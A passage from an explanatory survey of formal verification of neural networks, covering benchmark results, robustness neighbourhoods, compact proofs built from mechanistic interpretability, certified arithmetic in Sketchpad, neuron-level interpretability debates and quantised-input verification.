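is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive everywhere in between. Let y₂ be the sum of this expression over all the variables, so that y₂ is 0 only if none of them is a fraction.

The property to verify is that no input gives both y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. It is true exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and any counterexample is a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle. It could also solve every other problem in the class NP quickly, because computer scientists know how to translate them all into 3-SAT. Most computer scientists doubt that a method this fast exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't.

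Searching for a counterexample is no harder than the other problems in this class. Given the right activation pattern, a computer can quickly find the counterexample by solving a set of linear inequalities, so the difficulty lies in finding that pattern.

As with the hardness results for games, this doesn't show whether a particular network is hard to verify. The 2025 competition included 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles in roughly this way, with up to 100 variables. A puzzle with 100 variables has 2^100 possible assignments, but three verifiers settled all 100 queries.

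The construction also needs a separate input for every variable. With two inputs and a single layer, the number of patterns grows only with the square of the number of units, so a verifier could check them all. Fixing the number of pits has a similar effect in Kalah.

Difficulty can even differ between two networks that compute the same function. Suppose a unit is always on and its output z lies between 0 and 2. An engineer could replace it with

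ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z) + 1,

which always equals z. But each of the two new ReLUs can be on or off, so the verifier has to relax or split them. Li and Nguyen, who built one of the competition's benchmarks, wrote a program called ReluSplitter that makes networks harder to verify by turning units with a fixed state into units that can switch. Their benchmark combined original networks, including some from ACAS Xu, with altered versions, and α,β-CROWN settled 78 per cent of its queries. The alterations leave every input and every correct answer unchanged, so no count of inputs could predict the extra work.

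### Small networks that are hard to verify

A network can be hard to verify even if it has few inputs and few parameters. The Cersyve networks in the 2025 competition had two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Each combines a control system with a safety certificate, a function meant to show that the system will stay out of danger. The property being verified has to hold throughout a bounded space of possible states, not just near a few examples. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 12 queries, but NeuralSAT settled ten, PyRAT eight and NNV three. CORA gave a wrong answer to one query.

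Another group had just two inputs, each ranging from −2 to 2. Five verifiers settled all 32 queries. But nnenum, which had no trouble with ACAS Xu, proved only one of the 15 true properties, and NNV proved none.

A large network can be easier to verify if the query covers a smaller range of inputs. The competition also included image generators with five inputs and up to 68 million parameters. The 21 queries about them let each input vary only within a small range, and three verifiers settled all 21.

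Proving that a control system is stable can require millions of subproblems. Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, a page of collected benchmark results, lists 40 stability properties that α,β-CROWN proved after examining 142,293,985 subproblems, an average of 3.6 million each. The most thorough version of Zhou and colleagues' method needed 5,334,421 for the same 40 properties. That is 96 per cent fewer, but the listed verification time fell by only 27 per cent, from 115 seconds to 84. Tighter bounds take longer to calculate, so the number of subproblems is not an exact measure of the work either.

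### How much of the input space a query covers

These results are much less comprehensive than the success rates suggest, because most queries cover only a small neighbourhood of an input that somebody chose. The most common property is local robustness. For a chosen picture x₀ and a small number ε, it requires the network to give the same label to every picture x that satisfies

|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

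Cersyve's designers also note that most existing benchmarks cover either small changes to sample inputs or, as with ACAS Xu, only part of the space of possible states.

For the small vision transformers, ε was 1/255, which lets each of the 3,072 colour values in a picture change by at most one level out of 256. A single query can therefore cover as many as 3^3072 digital pictures, or about 5 × 10^1465. But the network accepts 256^3072 pictures, or about 10^7398, so covering them all would take more than 10^5900 successful queries, which is far too many to run.

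Some neighbourhoods are also small in everyday terms. One group of 100 queries in the competition tested whether a network would still recognise an indoor object after the camera moved by a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. A robot's camera moves much further than that in normal use. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the queries.

For the sentence classifiers, a language model first turned each of several rewordings of one sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and each query covered a box around those lists. The proof covers every point in the box but no sentences outside it. It also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers.

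Small neighbourhoods are also easier to verify. In the two-unit example, suppose x₁ stays between 0.8 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.2. Then x₁ − x₂ is always positive, both units stay on, and the verifier has nothing to split. As a neighbourhood grows, more units can switch on or off and the straight-line bounds become looser. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that bound-based methods can handle networks with millions of units but typically become less effective as the allowed changes increase.

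The shape of the neighbourhood also affects how tight the bounds are. Chiu and colleagues limited the total size of a change, measured as a straight-line distance, instead of limiting each pixel separately. The allowed pictures then form a ball. Standard methods enclose this ball in a box, and for a picture with 784 pixels the corners of the box are 28 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. A bound that holds for the whole box can therefore be far too loose for the ball. The method from Chiu and colleagues follows the ball's shape more closely. On five image networks, it raised verified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a verifier could prove were correctly and robustly labelled, by 17 to 57.5 per cent.

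Local robustness can't hold for every input, so even faster verifiers couldn't prove it everywhere. If a network labels one picture "cat" and another "dog", its label must change somewhere as one picture gradually turns into the other. Pictures close to that change have neighbours with a different label, so local robustness fails for them even if the network is right about every cat and dog. A proof about the whole input space would need a different property, and nobody has written one that captures correct recognition of pictures.

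An operator could instead run a verifier on each new picture as it arrives. This would avoid having to cover the input space in advance, but each check might take minutes, and some would end without an answer. Even a successful check would not show that the label is right.

Covering the whole input space is more realistic for networks with few inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so cutting the range of each in half divides the space into 2^5 = 32 boxes, which a verifier could check one at a time. Doing the same for a network that takes a picture with 3,072 colour values gives about 6 × 10^924 boxes.

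## The view that a smaller set of cases should be counted

Dividing a network's inputs into boxes replaces infinitely many cases with a finite list, but the list grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The way a particular network works may allow a much shorter list. On this view, the useful number is the size of the smallest set of cases whose correctness implies that all the others are correct.

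One case can be enough to check the earlier network, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). To show that the output never exceeds 3 when x is between 0 and 1, a checker only has to run the network on x = 1. The weight on x is positive, so a smaller x can't give a larger output.

Someone has to prove the link between the one case and the rest, and a stronger proof leaves fewer cases to run. The earlier set-based check of the same property didn't run the network on any input, so by that method the smallest set is empty. The size of the set therefore means little without knowing how much work the proof takes.

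### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off on networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Running the networks on all 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs gave an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent, or about 13,000 wrong answers per network.

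Each network has only about 8,000 parameters. Its single attention layer determines how much each of the four numbers contributes to the output. By examining the weights, the researchers found that a number's contribution is multiplied by about 3.4, on average, for each increase of 1 in its value. The layer then adds to each number's score in proportion to its contribution. For the input 12, 40, 41, 42, at this average rate, 42 contributes about 73 per cent of the total, 41 about 21 per cent and 40 about 6 per cent, so the network picks 42.

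The researchers used this explanation to write proofs that take less computation. One of them uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. In the input 7, 50, 20, 31, the largest number is 50 and the last is 31, which leaves two different small numbers, 7 and 20. This input lies, in effect, between simpler inputs that repeat one of the small numbers, such as 7, 50, 7, 31 and 20, 50, 20, 31. If the network picks 50 for every such simpler input, it must also pick 50 for the original.

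A simpler input is defined by its largest number, its last number, one other number and how often that other number appears. If the order of the first three numbers doesn't matter, there are about 179,000 simpler inputs, or one for every 94 original inputs. The proof covers every order by assuming the worst one. Computation falls by a much larger factor, about four million, because the program calculates the main parts of the network once and reuses the results.

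| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10^14 | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler inputs | 3.4 × 10^7 | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | 2.1 × 10^6 | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2.1 × 10^6 | 34.9% |

The second method guarantees less because each simpler input stands for many original ones. If the network gets a simpler input wrong, the proof excludes every original input that depends on it, even if the network gets most of those right. This leaves out an average of about 770,000 correctly handled inputs per network.

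The third method saves more work by grouping all numbers far enough below the largest. The network gives them so little attention that their exact values should hardly matter. The proof assumes the worst value in each group, which weakens the guarantee by another 25 percentage points.

Gross and colleagues also estimated how much of a network's behaviour each proof leaves unexplained, by counting the separate values that someone would still have to look up to describe the behaviour in full. The count is 2^30, or about a billion, for the exhaustive run, because the network produces 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs. It falls to about 16,000 for the second method and 8,000 for the third. Few published figures come closer to the smaller number that supporters of this view want, but in these experiments a lower count came with a weaker guarantee.

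### Why unexplained parts weaken a proof

Anyone writing a proof has to assume the worst case for whatever the proof doesn't calculate exactly. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that depend on the same quantity y. The parts are 0 and 10 when y is 0, and 10 and 0 when y is 1. The sum is always 10, but adding the lowest value of each part gives a lower bound of 0, because it combines values that never occur together. Interval bounds lose precision in the same way.

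Gross and colleagues often avoided this loss by moving the average of one part into the other before finding the lowest values. In the example, the first part becomes 10 for every y and the second becomes 0, so the bound is exact. Without this step, the third method's guarantee drops from 70.2 per cent to 34.9 per cent for the same network and amount of computation.

Small errors can also multiply. The pattern that makes the networks attend to larger numbers is about 620 times as strong as the next component, so a simple description captures almost all of it. But several matrices combine to produce that pattern. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the resulting proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that many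 networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

Later work has made the method more general but has not solved this problem. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it as a test for any explanation of a network's mechanism. A program takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound on accuracy. Wu and colleagues applied it in 2025 to networks that learn group operations, such as adding hours on a clock face. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), they showed that a more detailed explanation gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

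In all of this work, researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* sets out a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, which is a second network trained to describe the activity in many layers as a combination of features. Ideally, each feature has one recognisable meaning. The proof keeps track of how far this description could be from the real activity:

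error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from the layer,

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2, an error of 0.01 could grow to about 10 after ten layers, even before any new errors.

Some of the new error arises because several features act on the same neuron. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders to concentrate each neuron's input on one feature. In a language model with 33 million parameters, this raised the largest feature's share of the input from 30 to 60 per cent and left the description almost as accurate. When they strengthened this training somewhat, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 63 per cent of the full description's benefit, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. The bounds became meaningful for single layers but not for the whole model, so the procedure can't yet guarantee anything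 about the model's output.

### Arithmetic three cells at a time

Another way to avoid unexplained parts is to limit a network's input at each step. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) does this with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 0.8 billion parameters that accepts text and images. A conventional program, called the runtime, lays out a calculation on a grid like squared paper. It gives the model three cells at a time, along with a symbol for the current operation. The model outputs a digit, any carry or borrow, and in some procedures the next operation. The runtime writes this output on the grid and moves to the next three cells.

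To add 478 and 356, the model first receives 8 and 6 with no carry and outputs 14. The runtime writes 4 and carries 1. The model then receives 7, 5 and the carry, and outputs 13. Next it receives 4, 3 and the carry, and outputs 8. Finally, it receives three blank cells and signals that the sum is finished. The grid now shows 834.

Three cells can hold only a limited number of combinations. In addition, the carry is blank or 1, and each of the other cells is blank or one of ten digits, so there are 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible views. Other procedures need more:

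| Task | Possible views |
|---|---|
| Adding a column | 242 |
| Long multiplication | 1,553 |
| Subtracting a column | 242 |
| Estimating a digit in division | 400 |
| Lowering an estimate that is too high | 9 |
| Total | 2,446 |

With these steps, the runtime can also take square roots and find greatest common divisors. There are about 10^2000 pairs of thousand-digit numbers, but the same 242 views are enough to add any pair.

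#### Why the views are enough

Mohsenvand's Theorem 1 compares the model's calculation with a reference calculation that takes each answer from a table of correct ones. Let f(v) be the model's answer for a view v, and T(v) the correct answer. The theorem proves that the two calculations are identical at every step, for numbers of any length, if and only if

f(v) = T(v) for every view v that the reference calculation can reach.

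The proof that passing every view is enough uses induction, meaning that it shows each step is right if the steps before it were:

1. Both calculations start with the same grid.
2. Suppose the grids are still the same after t steps. The runtime then shows the model the same view that comes next in the reference calculation.
3. The model has passed that view, so it gives the correct answer, and the grids are the same after t + 1 steps.

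The calculations therefore agree after one step, then after two, and so on to the end. The argument holds however many digits the numbers have.

Conversely, if the model gets a reachable view wrong, it will make an error on at least one problem, because some reference calculation includes that view. This assumes that different answers always leave different marks on the grid. The reachable views are therefore exactly the cases to check for a guarantee on every problem, at least if the checker treats the model as a black box.

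The argument also holds only if the model keeps no memory between steps. Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests would be enough if the model could read its earlier steps, as language models normally do.

The unmodified model passed only 12 of the 2,446 views. Mohsenvand added about ten million trainable parameters and trained them on the complete table. Testing a network on its own training examples would normally be a serious mistake, because it could have memorised them and still fail on new ones. Here the table covers every case, so memorising it is enough.

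#### Margins and numerical error

A computer rounds numbers as it runs a network, and different machines round differently. A model that narrowly passes a view on one machine could fail it on another. Mohsenvand therefore recorded the margin of the correct output for each view.

The smallest margin was 3.02, for 5 + 6 with no carry. If rounding lowered the correct score by 1.5 and raised the best wrong score by 1.5, the correct output would still lead by 0.02. By Theorem 3, every answer stays the same if every score changes by less than half the smallest margin, which is 1.51 here.

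Rounding errors can be much larger than that. In earlier experiments, storing part of a preliminary model with four bits per number turned some margins from +9.4 to −8.9, which made correct answers wrong. Mohsenvand therefore ran the check on the system that would do the calculations, a web browser on an Apple M4 laptop. The model passed all 2,446 views in 3.5 minutes.

The laptop usually processes several views together to save time, and this changes the scores slightly. Mohsenvand tested random batches of 2, 4 and 32 views, and no score moved by more than 1.09. But there are more than 10^108 ways to fill a batch of 32, so nobody can try them all. The guarantee for batches therefore relies on a sample, unless somebody proves a limit on the changes. Processing one view at a time would avoid the problem but take longer.

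A different graphics processor needs its own check. By default, the program rechecks only the 10% of views with the smallest margins. This makes an error less likely to go unnoticed, but the guarantee holds only if all 2,446 views are rechecked.

#### What depends on conventional code

The certificate covers the model's answers but not the runtime, which is a few hundred lines of code for each procedure. The runtime must line up the digits correctly, choose the right cells and never show the model a view outside the table. The pencil-and-paper procedures it follows must also be correct. Mohsenvand proved the theorems in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but did not formalise these two assumptions about the runtime. Instead, the runtime checks at every step that the view is in the table. No view fell outside it in any experiment, including 1,000 random problems for each procedure.

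Dijkstra's plan for checking the multiplier was similar. In Sketchpad, a neural network takes the place of the small circuits that Dijkstra would have tested completely, and the runtime connects the network's answers.

Mohsenvand also compared Sketchpad with ten other language models on 220 sums and products. Sketchpad got all 220 right, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came second with 217. Its three errors were in sums of 300 and 1,000 digits and looked just like its correct answers. Sketchpad's perfect score could have been luck and doesn't prove that it will get the next sum right, but the 2,446 views provide that assurance.

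### Family relations in texts of any length

Some kinds of reasoning need more than three cells. To tell whether Anna is Cara's ancestor, a system may have to combine statements from opposite ends of a text. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) describes a small network, called a block, that does this alongside a language model with 7 billion parameters. The language model reads each sentence, such as "Anna is the mother of Ben", and the block links the facts.

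The block stores three yes-or-no bits for every pair of mentions of people. In each loop, it looks for a third mention that connects a pair. If Anna is linked to Ben and Ben to Cara, it can turn on a bit that links Anna to Cara. Mohsenvand trained the block only on yes-or-no answers, using texts of up to 16 statements. It then answered every test question correctly in texts of up to 1,000 statements, where the language model alone got 44 per cent right.

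Those tests still cover only a sample of texts. But whether the block turns on a bit depends on a limited number of input patterns and the bits that are already on, so a finite table can list every case. Bits that are already on can count toward turning on another bit but never against it, so extra facts can't undo a conclusion. Mohsenvand used this to reduce checking the infinite set of possible texts to two finite checks.

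One check covers every text where the right answer is no. Suppose the question is whether Anna is Eve's ancestor. The people in the text are either Anna's descendants or not, and Eve is in the second group. Mohsenvand maps every such text onto one small template with only these two groups. By induction on the loops, any bit that comes on in the full text also comes on for the matching pair in the template. So if the block outputs no on the template, it outputs no on every such text, however many people are in it.

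The other check covers texts where the answer is yes. There must then be a chain of statements from the ancestor to the descendant. Other statements in the text can add bits but can't remove any, so it is enough to check the chain by itself. The check looks for a set of bits that the block can always rebuild by joining the two halves of a chain. If it finds one, a chain of L statements produces a yes within

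t₀ + ⌈log₂ L⌉ + 1 loops,

where t₀ is a fixed number for that block and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithm appears because each loop can double the length of chain that the block has linked. For 1,000 statements, it adds only ten loops.

Mohsenvand trained 28 blocks, and 23 learned the task. The checks proved that all 23 answer correctly at every size, and Lean confirmed the proofs for nine of them. The other five of the 28 failed the checks. One of these five had given the right answer on all 3,000 random texts when it ran until nothing changed. But when stopped at the intended number of loops, it was wrong on chains of four or more statements because it extended its chains too slowly.

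Mohsenvand widened the argument for chains three times after seeing which blocks it missed. The results are still sound because each change added another valid way to prove a block correct. But the changes suggest that a failed check may come from a gap in the proof method or from a fault in the block.

The proofs have several conditions:

- The family relations must contain no cycles, so nobody can be their own ancestor.
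- Each statement and question must name two different people.
- The information that the block receives from the language model must be correct.

The last condition matters most in practice. The language model read 24,190 of 24,192 test sentences correctly. When the block used these readings one sentence at a time, its accuracy at 1,000 statements was 98.96 per cent, and the only errors came from chains that included a misread sentence. Combining the readings of all sentences with the same wording removed these errors in the tests, but the proofs don't cover this result.

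Free-form stories are harder for the language model to read. On CLUTRR, a collection of short stories about families, a related block found the right relation in 1,039 of 1,048 stories when it was given the stated relations directly, but its best result was 64.6 per cent when it relied on the language model's reading of the text. The block combined the readings differently, by looking for the most probable chain, so the two checks do not apply to it.

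### Were these networks too easy to check?

One might object that these networks are tiny, or that their designers arranged for them to be checkable. The first objection applies to Gross and colleagues' networks, which have about 8,000 parameters and one layer, but not to Sketchpad, whose model has about six times as many parameters as VGG-16, the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. Size makes little difference because Mohsenvand's check treats the model as a black box and runs it on 2,446 views. Checking a model a hundred times larger would take longer but would cover the same views.

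Sketchpad was designed to be checkable, as many reliable machines are, but the design requires somebody to divide the task into small steps in advance and supply the correct answer for each one. Anyone who can do this for arithmetic could also write an ordinary program, or store the 2,446 answers in a table, and get the same result with far less computation.

The approach could still be useful if a language model can work out when to use the checked procedure. Mohsenvand trained a version of Sketchpad to do this during a conversation, and it set up the right calculation for 92.8 per cent of unfamiliar word problems. But on a separate set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 54.9 to 49.1 per cent, apparently because the extra training made it worse at multi-step reasoning. The guarantee covers only the arithmetic, and most of the remaining errors occur before the model has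 chosen which calculation to run.

Gross and colleagues' networks are a fairer test in one respect, because they were trained in the ordinary way, with no special limits on how they worked. The proofs that needed less computation guaranteed an accuracy noticeably below the networks' true accuracy. Mohsenvand obtained complete guarantees by restricting what the networks could read or store. Whether the same approach can work for ordinary language models depends partly on how much usable structure their training produces.

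### Structure in ordinary language models

For years, many researchers thought individual neurons in large networks mixed too many concepts to be studied directly. For instance, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts stores unrelated ones together.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata's explanation is that the famous neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata also found that ordinary improvements to that image model's design made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata describes the essay as informal and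 a working hypothesis.

Several studies of language models support at least part of this argument. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that individual neurons describe a model's computation as compactly as the learned features that researchers usually substitute for them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) concluded that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when those neurons will be active.

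In November, Anthropic published related results in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model was active for two inputs that seem unrelated, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, but in both cases it made the word "John" more likely. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

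*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activity are counted separately. Both figures could be right, because someone could know the main job of most neurons without knowing how billions of connections combine them into an answer.

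#### How many neurons each word needs

If each step used only a few neurons, a proof might have less to cover. Tigges and colleagues tested one model by switching off all but the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, choosing them afresh for each token. The model's average prediction error, or loss, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

A reply on the forum LessWrong by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the test to 23 models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each needed to stay within the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many for each token. Anyone trying to explain a single step of a larger model therefore has more neurons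 to account for.

Sparse activity doesn't necessarily reduce the number of cases, either. There are about 10^486 ways to choose 320 neurons from 4,096, and the choice changes from token to token. Most of these combinations may never occur, but a proof would have to rule them out or cover them. The 2.9 per cent is also an average over sample text, so it doesn't limit how badly the reduced model could do on other text.

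#### Why a readable network is not yet a proven one

A single unexplained neuron, like the extra ReLU planted in the king-and-rook network, can invalidate a guarantee. Someone who can explain 90 per cent of the neurons may miss it, and missing it would barely lower the explanation's average accuracy.

Explanations also tend to fit a model's successes better than its failures. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and Zhang (2026) tested circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers isolate to explain how it does a task. These circuits were meant to explain how GPT-2 small works out which person a sentence refers to. On prompts the model got right, the circuits gave the same answer 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the time. On prompts it got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of the time. Someone who checked these circuits instead of the model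 would miss most of the model's errors.

Some explanations of a language model's processing change when its input is reworded. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined the simpler networks that researchers train to imitate parts of a language model and make its features readable. They measured the overlap between the 20 most active features before and after rewording a sentence, from 0 (none in common) to 1 (all in common). With one imitation of GPT-2, replacing a single word with a synonym reduced the overlap to 0.27 in the worst layer, and rephrasing the whole sentence reduced it to 0.05. In one example, a request about cultivating a pathogen produced features related to workplace culture after a synonym replaced one of its words.

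Ladner and Althoff then used a neural network verifier to calculate how far an imitation could depart from the real layer. Listing every combination of synonyms would have taken too long, so they enclosed the combinations in a continuous set and bounded the difference across all of it. Training one imitation of a GPT-2 layer to keep this bound small reduced it by about 90 per cent. Even so, only two or three of its 20 most active features could be proved to survive every synonym replacement in the set.

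Some of this instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, because replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21 per cent of cases. Even a perfect explanation of the model would have to change when its predictions do. These proofs also cover one layer at a time, because current verifiers can't track the whole set of reworded sentences through a complete language model.

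Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks fully. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's priorities have shifted over the past year towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months, including monitoring models for unwanted behaviour and investigating its causes. A partial explanation of a model can help with both, but a proof about every input has to account for the parts that the explanation leaves out.

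## Whether continuous inputs differ in kind from board positions

A rook has a finite number of squares to stand on, but a sensor reading can take any of infinitely many values in a range. On one view, this separates networks from games completely, because a count of positions can't be compared with an infinite set. The opposing view is that a computer stores each input in a fixed number of bits, so a network's input space is finite, like a game's state space.

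Whether continuous inputs differ in kind from board positions depends on what is being checked. Most verifiers analyse a mathematical function that accepts real numbers, which gives it infinitely many possible inputs. The program that runs the network accepts only the numbers that its computer can store, so its possible inputs are finite in number, like board positions.

### How many numbers a computer can store

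A 32-bit number has at most 2^32 possible values, about 4.3 billion, so a checker can run a small network with one such input on all of them. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, ran 16 networks that approximate a wavy curve on every 32-bit value between −2 and 3. That range contains about 2.15 billion values, half of all the possible ones, because floating point, the usual format, packs numbers more densely near zero.

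Each additional 32-bit input multiplies the number of possible inputs by 4.3 billion. With the earlier budget of 10^26 operations, a checker could run a network with 100,000 parameters on all 1.8 × 10^19 pairs of 32-bit numbers, but not on all 7.9 × 10^28 triples. An ACAS Xu network takes five inputs, which gives the 2^160 (about 10^48) combinations counted earlier. That number is finite but far too large for anyone to check them all.

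A finite set of inputs does not make verification easier in general. A computer can quickly find real numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, but the same problem is NP-complete if some of the numbers must be whole. Rounding causes similar trouble inside a network. A ReLU's graph has two straight pieces, which a verifier can treat as two cases, but in 8-bit arithmetic it becomes a step function with up to 256 levels. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, point out that the usual linear methods become extremely inefficient on such functions. They also prove that verifying a rounded network exactly can be PSPACE-hard, which suggests that rounding makes the problem harder than the real-number version, which is NP-complete.

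Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, corrected that reading. They attributed the harder result to Henzinger and colleagues' property language, which can refer to individual bits of the output. The proof of that result also relies on numbers with exponentially many bits. Alsmann and colleagues showed that if the network's precision is fixed, verification is NP-complete, as it is for real numbers, whether or not properties can refer to individual bits.

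### A grid and a limit on the rate of change

If a network's output can't change quickly as its input changes, one run also limits what the output can be at nearby inputs. A verifier can't draw that kind of conclusion from a single entry in a bare list of stored values.

Write m(x) for the margin at an input x, and suppose somebody has proved that

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L × (the largest change in any one input),

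where L is the rate limit. If L is 20, for example, moving every input by up to 0.005 changes the margin by at most 0.1. Now let each of d inputs range from 0 to 1, and cut each range into pieces of width h. This divides the input space into boxes, or cells. No point in a cell is more than h/2 from the centre in any input, so

m(x) ≥ m(centre) − L h / 2

for every x in the cell. If the margin at the centre is greater than L h / 2, it stays positive throughout the cell, and a single run has settled infinitely many inputs.

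The earlier two-unit network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), needs only one cell. At the centre of the square, where both inputs are 0.5, y is 1. Everywhere in the square, y equals either 2x₂ or x₁ + x₂, and neither changes by more than twice the larger of the changes in x₁ and x₂, so L is 2. Each input is at most 0.5 from its value at the centre, so y can't fall below 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, which is its true minimum.

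Finding that value of L required knowing both formulas. A cruder estimate adds the two units' rate limits of 2 each to get 4. A single run then proves only that y ≥ −1. To prove that y ≥ −0.5, the verifier needs a grid of four cells. The lowest value of y at their centres is 0.5, and within a cell y can fall at most 4 × 0.25 = 1 below its value at the centre.

A grid has (1/h)^d cells. With h = 0.01, the numbers are:

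| Inputs | Cells in the grid | Combinations of 32-bit patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.3 × 10^9 |
| 2 | 10^4 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 5 | 10^10 | 1.5 × 10^48 |
| 784 | 10^1568 | 10^7552 |

An ACAS Xu network takes about 26,000 operations to run, so running it once in each of 10^10 cells would take 2.6 × 10^14 operations. A processor that performs 10^13 operations a second would finish in less than a minute. Treating the five inputs as continuous therefore makes the task smaller, as long as the rate limit is low enough for cells of this size.

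With 784 inputs, no choice of h makes the grid manageable. Even dividing each input's range in half gives 2^784 cells, or about 10^236. That is also the number of possible black-and-white pictures with 28 × 28 pixels, which are discrete, like board positions. The number of inputs therefore contributes much more to the growth than their continuity does.

The number of cells also depends on the rate limit, L. The cells must be narrower than 2m/L, where m is the smallest margin at any cell's centre, so an estimate of L that is ten times too high multiplies the number of cells by 10^5 in five dimensions. No cell is small enough at a point where the label changes, because the margin there is zero. A verifier can use large cells where the margin is large and divide only the others, as branch and bound does when it splits the inputs.

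A verifier that has to cover only the neighbourhood of one picture can skip the grid and check that the margin exceeds L × ε, where ε is the greatest allowed distance between an altered picture and the original, and L is now the rate limit per unit of that distance. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, applied this rule to networks trained to have low rate limits. For a network that reads handwritten digits, ε was a straight-line distance of 0.3. This lets all 784 pixels change by up to two grey levels at once, so each neighbourhood contains at least 3^784 digital pictures, or about 10^374. The rule certified 95.74 per cent of 10,000 test pictures, if rounding is ignored.

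### Rounding the inputs on purpose

An engineer can also make the output constant within each cell, so that nobody has to prove a rate limit. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, put an extra step in front of a collision-avoidance network, which rounds each input to the nearest value on a short list. The list has 32 distances, 41 angles to the other aircraft, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft, so the network can only ever receive

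32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672

different inputs. Running the larger of their two networks on all of them took 0.87 seconds on one processor core. After that single sweep, anyone could test any number of properties against the stored outputs. A verifier called ReluVal, which analyses the weights, took 171 seconds to check one property of the same network without rounding.

The drawback of rounding the inputs is that the system ignores any difference between two situations that round to the same values. Jia and Rinard considered this acceptable because the networks replace a lookup table with the same grid points, and using the nearest table entry had given effective advice in earlier simulations. Their larger network recommended the same action as the table at 98.5 per cent of the entries. They had to train their own networks because the table behind the original ACAS Xu networks was not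 public.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) notes that rounding works only when there are few inputs, then extends the technique from single outputs to whole encounters between aircraft. It rounds the state of the encounter and searches backwards from unsafe states to see whether the system could reach them, much as retrograde analysis works backwards from finished games. Starting from the unsafe states reduces the number of cells the search has to examine.

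### An early exhaustive search over changes to images

A grid covering every possible picture would be too large to search, so the first attempts at exhaustive search covered a small region around one picture. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) replaced the continuous region with a finite set of steps, on the grounds that digital pictures already have discrete pixel values. The user chose a region in which every picture should have the same label. Their program looked for a sequence of steps that changed the label.

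Much of the search took place inside the network. For a network that classifies digits, the program selected at most 150 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer and could raise each by 1, lower it by 1, or leave it unchanged. When the label changed, the program worked back to a picture that would produce those values. For most of the digits tested, changing fewer than 100 values was enough to change the label. With a limit of 40, the program could finish its search without finding a change of label, and it classed those pictures as safe. For another network, the program took about 20 minutes to change the label of a stop sign to a speed limit of 30.

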